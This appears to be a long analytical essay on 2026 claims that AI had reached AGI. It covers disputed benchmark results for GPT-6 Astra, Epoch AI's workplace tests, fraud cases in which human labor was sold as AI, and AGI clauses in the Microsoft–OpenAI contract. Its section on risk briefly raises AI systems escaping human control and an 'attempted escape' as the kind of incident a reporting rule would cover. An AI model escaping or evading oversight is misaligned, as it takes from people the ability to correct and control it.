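Some changes helped OpenAI's rivals. Fable 5.1's score on a health test, for example, rose from 56.6 to 58.1 percent. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said such late changes were not unusual.

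Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also objected that the technical document for Astra did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a change from 4.2 to 2 percent is noise. The FrontierMath scores are close to those a test of 41 problems would produce. If it had 41, Fable 5.1's fall of almost ten points came from only four problems.

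Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6 percent in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9 percent in the published post. These scores match ARC Prize's adapter results for maximum and high effort, respectively, so OpenAI probably switched to the better of the two runs. The post says that its scores are the highest at any effort. None of these changes affects the case for general intelligence much, because Astra's own FrontierMath score stayed at 97.6 percent and ARC Prize published its results separately.

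### How much the jump shows

With the standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5 percent in March to 62.7 percent in September. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, so Astra was outdoing the more successful players. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could complete the games, and it acknowledges that Astra's results disproved this.

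This is stronger evidence of adaptability than any of the earlier claims had. GPS needed a person to describe each problem and Gato needed demonstrations, but Astra had to discover what each game was about. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimization, but those warnings do not apply to this result, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and used the same standard harness for every model.

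The score used for the human comparison counts moves in the game, but not the thinking between them or the cost. Astra's maximum-effort run with the adapter cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, though no public evidence shows that it did. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had evidently been trained on a good deal of material from the older ARC grid puzzles. ARC Prize noticed that when the model was given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, it correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned colors or the name of the test. The possibility that Astra had similar training makes its result weaker evidence about other kinds of tasks.

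ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra an AGI. Its main reason was that the games have a narrow format, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals. The same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite way to win. Tasks such as starting a business or settling a family argument lack both features.

ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. This position is logical. A system that cannot learn simple games that ordinary people can learn lacks something that general intelligence requires, but learning them would remove only that reason for doubt, and others may remain. Some people will still see the position as moving the goalposts, since ARC Prize had presented the test as a way for the public to judge how close AI was to human-level general intelligence.

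Astra improved enormously at one kind of task that had been very hard for models, but only modestly on broader measures. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index of general capability put Astra first at launch with 166 points, only four more than Sol. TNW reports that on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1.

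Researchers who had worked on AGI for years disagreed about the Astra announcement. George Musser interviewed three of them for Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas repeated his view that language models had been general for years because language gives access to an open-ended range of tasks, which would make the announcement late. Joscha Bach thought the announcement was premature because a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less text.

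Goertzel said that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first point is a strange objection to the claim that Astra has human-level intelligence, because if it could do everything Goertzel can, it would have a strong claim to be an AGI. He presumably meant only the work he had given it, which is a small part of what he can do.

### Tests that Astra had not taken

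A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a group of researchers in the field, compared what Astra had done with proposed tests for AGI. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that there is no generally accepted test, and that no one had directly evaluated Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

Even for the oldest proposal, Turing's imitation game, the comparison lists only evidence from earlier GPT models. The same is true of the Lovelace Test, which asks a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. Other proposals on the AGI Society's list would be harder to run:

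- In the Coffee Test, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee.
- In the Robot Student Test, it enrolls at a university, takes the same classes as people and earns a degree.
- In the Employment Test, it does the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay.

OpenAI's launch results contain nothing like the first two. They include many tests of professional work, but completing separate tasks is not the same as holding a job, which requires noticing what needs doing and remembering last month's mistakes. The Coffee Test also needs a robot, so not taking it counts against Astra only if the definition of AGI includes physical tasks.

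The list also includes ten challenges from Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. One is to learn almost any new video game quickly, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are directly relevant to it. Others are to write Pulitzer-worthy books and make Nobel-worthy discoveries. Forrester objects that several of the challenges describe superintelligence. That seems right, since hardly anyone could pass them. A fair test of human-level generality would require many unfamiliar tasks of ordinary difficulty.

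The AGI Society also addressed confusion over Astra's role in a mathematical proof. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is therefore no evidence that Astra is generally intelligent, though Astra's work on the checkable version shows that it is good at formal mathematics. Astra did contribute to another result, described in OpenAI's launch post. Mathematicians had shown that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and Astra helped lower that bound to 186.

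### Real work by the end of 2026

In October, Epoch AI ran a test closer to the Employment Test. As Mantell and Stewart describe, it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff judged the results as they would a colleague's, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 came first with an average of 65 percent.

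They stress that 65 percent is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work. In one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

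The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgment. One would expect this weakness given ARC Prize's caution about closed games. But the range of tasks the models could do was also growing. Epoch had dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

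In Epoch's November report on the next generation, Hong found that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still did not meet the standard for employees. The research firm SemiAnalysis found similar unevenness across 206 other tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

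Some claims were worded more carefully by then. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Fable 5.2 is already AGI by Agüera y Arcas's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes any system that is still far below human level at one broad mental ability, however good it is at the rest.

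## What the appearance of generality does to investment and marketing

Epoch AI could give the models it tested real tasks and have its own staff grade the results. An investor deciding whether to fund a company may see only a pitch, a demonstration and some figures from the company. Unlike Epoch, the investor also has to estimate how much work the system will eventually do, including work nobody has tried it on.

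### The price of a small chance

A narrow product such as a program that reads X-rays can earn no more than hospitals spend on reading X-rays, and its maker would have to develop another product to sell to law firms as well. A system that could learn unfamiliar jobs would not be limited to one market, so investors value it by all the work it might do.

They don't have to be sure that it is general. Suppose an invented company would be worth $20 billion if its system is narrow and $2 trillion if it is general. If p is the probability that the system is general, then:

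Value = p × $2,000 billion + (1 − p) × $20 billion

| Believed probability of generality | Value of the company |
|---|---|
| 1% | $39.8 billion |
| 5% | $119 billion |
| 10% | $218 billion |

Each extra percentage point adds $19.8 billion, almost as much as the whole narrow business. An investor who moves from 5 to 10 percent will pay $99 billion more for the company while still thinking that its system is probably narrow. A high price therefore doesn't prove that investors have mistaken narrow AI for AGI, because they may be knowingly betting on an unlikely outcome. But the price depends mostly on p and on the $2 trillion, and both are guesses. For instance, if several companies built general systems, competition would lower the prices they could charge, and customers would keep much of the benefit.

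A demonstration should raise p only if a narrow system would have been less likely than a general one to succeed at it. Suppose an investor starts at 5 percent, sees an impressive demonstration, and assumes that a general system was twice as likely to succeed. That raises p to 9.5 percent and the valuation to about $209 billion. If the seller picked tasks that the system was certain to manage, a narrow system would have done just as well, so p should have stayed at 5 percent and the investor has overvalued the company by $90 billion.

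The result of a demonstration depends heavily on who picks the tasks. If a system can do 70 percent of a buyer's jobs, a seller who knows which ones can give a flawless demonstration every time. If the buyer picked ten jobs at random, the system would complete all ten only about 2.8 percent of the time (0.7^10). But the buyer can run this test only if the seller grants access to the system. The test also wouldn't detect a seller who secretly had people doing the work, because people can do unfamiliar jobs.

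### Human labor sold as AI

Nate was a New York startup with a shopping app. A customer who found a pair of sneakers on a retailer's website would tap "buy", and the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and pay. Other software could do this on particular sites. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, emphasized breadth in his pitch to early investors, which described "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere".

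In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces laws against defrauding investors, sued Saniger. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that contract workers, mainly in the Philippines, placed virtually all the early orders by hand. In February 2020 an investment fund employee asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%" and was above 99% on the sites his target customers used most. In June 2021 a Nate employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

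Two funds invested $4 million each in the spring of 2020. A second round raised about $34 million in June 2021, when Saniger also sold $3 million of his own shares. According to the SEC, investors lost almost all of their money.

They had made some attempt to check. The employee who asked about failures also successfully bought something through the app. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that staff could complete those people's orders promptly. Federal prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York) alleges that he also restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a "trade secret".

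The funds might have caught the problem by placing a few dozen orders at once, from addresses that Nate didn't recognize, and timing them. Saniger had told one of the funds that an average order took 10 seconds, and the SEC says that manual orders would have taken substantially longer. This test would have removed the hidden help without changing the task, as Pfungst did when he put blinkers on Clever Hans.

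Nate failed to raise more money after a news article questioned its technology in June 2022, and it closed the following January. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and went free on a $250,000 bond. He faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's memorandum from mid-2026, describes both cases as still in their early stages, with a status conference in the criminal case set for November 5, 2026. It calls the dispute the first over AI claims to head toward trial instead of a settlement, so no verdict yet shows how far liability for AI washing extends. (AI washing, a term modeled on "greenwashing", means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI.)

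### Narrow AI sold as general

Nate's later history comes close to a second kind of misrepresentation, in which the software is real but much narrower than the seller says. In the fall of 2021 the company began to process a significant share of orders with "bots". The SEC says these could buy only from websites on which someone had trained them. Saniger knew the weakness of such programs, because he had said in his own pitch that bots "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site". In its pitch for the second round, Nate had promised neural networks that "transact on websites in the same way consumers do".

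The SEC argues that this promise mattered because it indicated to investors how "advanced and scalable" the technology was. A system that shops as a person does can use a new store at no extra cost, whereas a bot needs more training for each store and repairs whenever a store changes its pages. But the bots appeared only after the second funding round had closed, so the investors in the case had been shown, and had funded, human labor sold as AI.

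DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The slogan implied broad ability, because a lawyer has to deal with whatever problem a client brings. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the agency made the settlement final in early 2025.

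Most of the SEC's other AI cases have little to do with generality. Quinn Emanuel describes two investment advisers that the SEC found did not have the AI capabilities they advertised. Both settled in March 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. Delphia, which had said that it used AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", paid $175,000. The advertising company Kubient told investors that its AI tool prevented about 300 percent more ad fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that the company had analyzed no actual data to support this. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was sentenced to a year and a day.

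Calling ordinary software AI is common well beyond these cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* reports that many automated investment services advertise themselves as "AI-powered" but use preset templates to allocate customers' money. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025) cites a German review of AI in public administration, which found that projects described as AI-based often used conventional software. Private investors have begun to sue as well. Quinn Emanuel counts 7 securities class actions over AI in the United States in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

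Theranos, a blood-testing company, may be the closest precedent for selling narrow technology as broad. It raised more than $700 million by saying that its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The SEC alleged that the machine could run only a few of them and that Theranos tested most samples on modified equipment from other manufacturers. Regulators could establish this because a blood test either works on a given machine or doesn't. Showing that an AI system is not general would be much harder, because regulators would first have to define "general."

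### Sincere overestimation

A founder who has watched a model do fifty different jobs may sincerely expect it to do the fifty-first, but may be wrong for the same reasons as the users in the experiments on human projection. That sincerity may make the founder more convincing to investors. An investor who overestimates p loses the same amount whether the founder is sincere or lying.

The law distinguishes deception from sincere error, but less sharply than one might expect. One of the SEC's two claims against Saniger requires that he acted knowingly or recklessly. The other also covers negligence, so a founder who sincerely believed in a product but never looked at its failure rate could still be liable. Expecting a product to work in the future is also no defense for falsely saying that it works now. According to the prosecutors, Saniger had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists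 to develop it. He may well have expected it to work one day, but he allegedly told investors that it already did.

Vague claims are much safer than specific ones. "Automation is above 90 percent" is either true or false when someone says it. Brockman's remark at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, that it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, could hardly be shown to be false. Quinn Emanuel advises companies to take "particular care with concrete, verifiable metrics". This is sensible, but a cautious company could also follow the advice by talking less about automation rates and more about general intelligence.

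Fraud may also lead investors to make the opposite mistake and dismiss AI that works. Matthew Podolsky, then the acting US attorney in Manhattan, said when he announced the charges that such deception "makes investors skeptical of real breakthroughs". An investor who lost money on Nate might reasonably turn down the next company that offers an AI shopping assistant, even if its assistant works.

### AGI as a contract term

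For several years, whether a system counted as AGI also had legal consequences. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition suits an organization that means to sell work, but it doesn't mention adaptability. A collection of autonomous narrow programs that outperformed people at most of today's jobs would meet it, even if none of them could learn a job created next year. The charter also doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by number of jobs, hours worked or wages earned.

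Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that it defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to The Decoder, this was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from belonging to a single profit-driven company.

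When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, the two companies added a second test, "Sufficient AGI". The Decoder, citing The Information, says Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Documents OpenAI gave investors put those profits at about $100 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from the same period. A return of $92 billion would be about seven times the $13 billion Microsoft had invested.

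News reports often summarized this as OpenAI and Microsoft defining AGI as $100 billion in profit. The reported wording is about what a system is *capable* of earning, so the board would still have had to make a judgment. The threshold makes sense in a contract because it protects Microsoft until it can expect its full return, but it fails as a definition of general intelligence. A program that only placed advertisements might earn $100 billion, and a system that could learn any job would earn nothing if its maker gave it away.

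The clause gave the two companies opposite interests, because an early declaration of AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations and a late one would have preserved Microsoft's rights. Only OpenAI could make the declaration, and Fortune (2025) writes that Microsoft reportedly worried it would do so prematurely. Altman was suggesting at the time that AGI was near, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed such talk as hype and "benchmark-hacking" and said the real test would be whether the world economy grew by 10 percent a year. Each man's view matched his company's interest under the contract, though both may have been sincere.

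In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The published terms (OpenAI, 2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. The panel's verdict also mattered less under these terms, because Microsoft could now keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even after AGI. In April 2026 the companies made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026), and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

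| Agreement | Who would decide | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 addition | OpenAI's board, judging potential profits | Microsoft's exclusive rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an expert panel to verify | Revenue payments to Microsoft, its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods (which would end by 2030 anyway) |
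| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: payments run to 2030 with a cap, and a non-exclusive license runs to 2032 |

Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent. If OpenAI took in $50 billion in a future year, the panel's verdict under the 2025 terms would have determined who was entitled to $10 billion of it.

Brockman spoke of an AGI era in September 2026, after the clause had gone and such words no longer affected what OpenAI owed Microsoft. This is some evidence that the clause was not the main reason for OpenAI's talk of AGI.

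A similar condition may survive in OpenAI's agreement with Amazon. In February 2026, Amazon promised to invest $15 billion immediately and $35 billion later. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon's $50B OpenAI Investment Tied to AGI Milestone or IPO*, The Information reported before the announcement that the later sum would depend on an AGI milestone or a public offering of OpenAI's shares. The official filing confirms the public offering as one trigger but redacts the definition of the other. GeekWire interpreted Altman's statement to CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," as ruling out AGI as the other trigger. Taken literally, though, his statement rules out only deals that would end when AGI is reached, so AGI could still trigger the payment.

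### The argument that AGI is a sales term

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call AGI a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mostly suit the finances of the people trying to build it. They cite the charter, the $100 billion threshold, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition". They think the term is meant to inspire awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik likewise told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". The older term, "artificial intelligence", also had a financial purpose. Rehak notes that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced it in 1955 in a proposal for research funding.

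Hanna and Bender think the term "AGI" makes people believe that a program good at one thing, predicting words, can do science by itself or solve climate change, and that it gives companies and governments an excuse to neglect present problems. They write that promises of AGI helped motivate both Stargate, a huge American data-center project, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed in 2025 and the Senate later rejected.

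The history of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft supports this point about definitions. Each change in the test for AGI came with a new financial agreement, and none followed a discovery about intelligence. But the vagueness did not serve every seller in the same way. Microsoft sells AI too, and it wanted a demanding standard. OpenAI has also come to rely on the term AGI less. Index.vn reports that OpenAI's 2018 charter mentioned it 12 times and that the company's 2026 principles emphasize it much less.

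Hanna and Bender's claim about what the programs can do is weaker. A language model produces its output by predicting words, but that doesn't limit what the output can accomplish, just as typing a program one key at a time doesn't limit what the program can do. We also can't infer much about a product from the vagueness of the word used to advertise it. Food companies profit from the vague word "healthy", but some food is good for people. Hanna and Bender give good reasons to ignore the label when deciding what a system is worth, but an investor who ignored it would still have to find out what the system can do.

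### What investors may be paying for

Investors can put a high price on an AI company without believing in AGI at all. OpenAI's funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $730 billion before $110 billion of new money, or $840 billion in total. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year for ten years. The company would then have to be worth $840 billion × 1.1^10, or about $2.2 trillion, in 2036. If the market values it at 25 times its annual profit, it would need to earn about $87 billion a year. (New shares issued along the way would raise the figure.)

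That is an enormous profit, but Apple and Alphabet have both earned more in a year, mostly from phones and advertising. OpenAI could conceivably reach it with products that are useful in many kinds of office work but cannot learn an unfamiliar job. The price depends more on expectations than on current earnings. The Decoder reported in late 2024 that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

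Recent agreements also fit the view that investors are betting on sales. Since April 2026 Microsoft has been entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue whatever the technology turns out to be, and it owns a stake in the company that was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. The only known event that would oblige Amazon to pay its $35 billion is a public offering, which requires a company to publish its accounts.

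By late 2026 investors could point to measured progress too, including the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores and the charts Epoch had partly automated. Customers will pay for a good chart whether or not the system that drew it is general. But none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for its staff, and a business can't charge full price for work that needs revising.

### Telling hype from justified expectation

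Revenue is better evidence than a demonstration, but it matters who is paying. OpenAI has agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft and to expand an existing contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years. Both companies have invested in OpenAI, so some of the growth in their cloud businesses will come from a company they helped finance. Payments to OpenAI from a bank or hospital with no stake in it are much stronger evidence of demand, especially if the customer renews after a year of use, since a first contract may show only that the demonstration was persuasive.

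People renew contracts for narrow software all the time, so even customer loyalty doesn't show that a system is adaptable. To judge adaptability, an investor could look at what the company spends to enter each new field. For example, two companies might each sell AI products in five fields and have equal revenue. The first spent $100 million per field on training data, specialists and custom software. The second spent $100 million on the first field, then $60 million, $35 million, $20 million and $10 million on the others. Their products have the same breadth and would look alike in a demonstration. But the first company will probably need another $100 million to enter a sixth field, while the second may need less than $10 million. Investors therefore have a reason to value the second company, but not the first, for work it doesn't yet do.

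The investor would have to count all the labor, including contractors who correct the system's output. Otherwise a company could appear to cut its costs by moving work from its engineers to a call center, and its accounts would be as misleading as Nate's demonstrations.

Forecasts can also help if they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have said they want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. Investors could learn far more from the forecast if OpenAI chose the research tasks, the budget and the passing grade now, and had someone else grade the results.

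## Misjudged risk, from overrating generality and from dismissing it

Investors who misjudge an AI system mostly lose money. Governments, companies and the public may also guard against the wrong dangers, whether the system is less general than they believe or more general.

| | Observers believe it is general | Observers believe it is not general |
|---|---|---|
| It is general | They are right, and can prepare for tasks that nobody has tested. | They guard only against what it has already done, and what it learns next surprises them. |
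| It is not general | They prepare for abilities it lacks, neglect its present failures, and may ignore later warnings. | They are right, but may wrongly assume that a narrow system is harmless. |

The table is a simplification, because generality comes in degrees and observers disagree with one another. A country can also make both mistakes at once. Its government might plan for machines that could run a ministry, while its hospitals never ask whether a chatbot could help someone break into their records.

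### What overrating costs

Regulators, journalists and safety researchers have limited time. If they believe that a system is an AGI or soon will be, they will reasonably spend much of that time on what an AGI might do, such as escape human control. If the system is narrow, much of that effort is wasted, and fewer people are watching for the ordinary mistakes it makes, such as rejecting valid insurance claims. A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that the people most vocal about "existential risks" from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.

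Even if warnings help the industry, that has no bearing on whether they are correct. Attention to one danger also need not reduce attention to another. For example, a rule requiring developers to report serious incidents could cover both a batch of wrongly rejected claims and an AI system's attempted escape.

Overrating generality also makes later warnings less credible. In an invented example, a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable forecaster's warnings come true 60 percent of the time, and an unreliable one's 10 percent, so the listener should give the next warning a 35 percent chance of coming true. After two false alarms, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 50 to 16 percent, and the chance that the next warning comes true falls to 18 percent.

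Forecasters can make their warnings specific, so that a failed prediction about AGI doesn't count against a measurement of what a system can do to a power grid. Asking for more trust won't solve the problem, because the listener is reasoning correctly.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the arrival of AGI should not drive decisions at all. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, were responding to the release of OpenAI's model o3, which some prominent commentators called a kind of AGI. They argue roughly as follows:

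1. The first nuclear weapon was a milestone because nobody could miss it and it changed the world at once.
2. Nobody could observe the arrival of AGI in this way. If the definition depends on economic impact, people can apply it only after AI has spread through the economy. If it depends on humanlike thinking, they would have to see how the system works inside. If it depends on test scores, developers can train for the tests.
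3. AGI would not change the world at once either. Businesses would first have to build products, retrain staff and reorganize work, which took decades with electricity and computers.
4. Nor would it suddenly become uncontrollable. Capability is what a system can do, while power is what its surroundings let it do, such as order materials or direct experiments. People decide how much power to grant.
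5. A company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives nobody a reason to act.

The second step is persuasive, and the confusion over GPT-6 Astra in 2026 supports it. The conclusion was too strong even in 2025, when such an announcement could have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. But Microsoft would have lost those rights because of a contract, not because of the technology's capabilities.

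The third step is reassuring only about effects that require wide adoption. A bank may need ten years to reorganize around AI, but a criminal working alone can use it without retraining a staff first. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. They also make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. They doubt it will happen, but want early warning systems for it in case they are wrong. So they accept the need to watch for a specific dangerous ability, and object only to watching for AGI.

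### Preparing before anyone is certain

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, the blogger oliviahelens argues that people must prepare for what is coming, and that governance and technical work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) are urgent. The post also suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may explain its readership but doesn't show that it is wrong.

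A better reply is to compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2 percent. The forecaster with two false alarms still has an 18 percent chance of being right next time, so the listener should take the precaution even though the warning is probably wrong.

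In 2026, organizations that waited for public confirmation of a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks apparently lost about two months. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and the defenses against them, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still had not seen one by November 3, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September.

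Comparing costs can justify almost anything, though, if the imagined loss is large enough. A 1 in 50,000 chance of losing $50 trillion would justify spending $1 billion to prevent the loss, and nobody can estimate such a probability. Some preparations may also be pointless or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose a government "Manhattan Project for AGI", partly because nobody could tell when it had succeeded. The case for acting early is strongest for precautions that would be useful even if the warning were wrong, such as fixing security holes, which human hackers also exploit.

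### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, reputedly joked, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites the history of chess. People once regarded mastery of the game as a pinnacle of human intellect, but decided it was not enough to show intelligence after machines achieved it.

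People were right to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after Deep Blue, which played superb chess and could do nothing else. The AI effect becomes a mistake when people also treat the ability as unimportant. Being narrow did not make Deep Blue easier to beat at chess, and a narrow program that was equally good at breaking into computers would be no easier to keep out than a general one with the same skill.

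It is also a mistake to stop treating a task as a sign of general intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at it, without asking how the machine did it. No success could then count as evidence of general intelligence. The best protection is to say beforehand what a success would show. For example, ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so its caution after scores rose steeply in 2026 was not just the AI effect.

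### The AGI fallacy

People can make a related mistake about tasks that machines cannot do yet:

1. This task needs AGI.
2. AGI is fifty years away.
3. So this task is fifty years away.

This is sometimes called the AGI fallacy. The argument is valid, but its first premise is often a guess. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. Eighteen years later, Deep Blue beat the world champion, and it could only play chess. Similarly, someone who thought that only an AGI could fake a convincing video of a politician's speech would have seen no need to prepare for forgeries soon.

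Even a little doubt about the first step can change a forecast considerably. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within five years. If a task certainly needs AGI, the chance that AI will do it by then is at most 10 percent. But suppose they are only 70 percent sure that it needs AGI, and think that developers would have an even chance of finding a narrower method if one exists. If an AGI could do the task as soon as it arrived, the chance becomes:

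1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.235, or about 24 percent

The same guess can also make people overrate AI. Someone who believes that a task needs AGI will conclude that AGI has arrived when they see a machine do it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

A mathematical proof put both habits to a new test in 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI system Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a function closely related to the prime numbers equals zero. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On November 21, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs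 had confirmed the proof.

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, as saying that a week earlier forecasters were still predicting the proof for 2035. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) titled his blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. He was mocking people who use "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021, but many readers missed the joke.

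The proof is strong evidence against the idea that AI can only repeat what it has read, because there was no finished proof to read. It also shows extraordinary depth in one field. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realized AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work.

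Yudkowsky also notes that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades, which removes the suspicion that someone picked the example after the fact. After earlier results, a skeptic could ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The decades of warnings don't show that the Riemann hypothesis was as hard for AI as for people, and assuming so would be projecting human difficulty onto AI.

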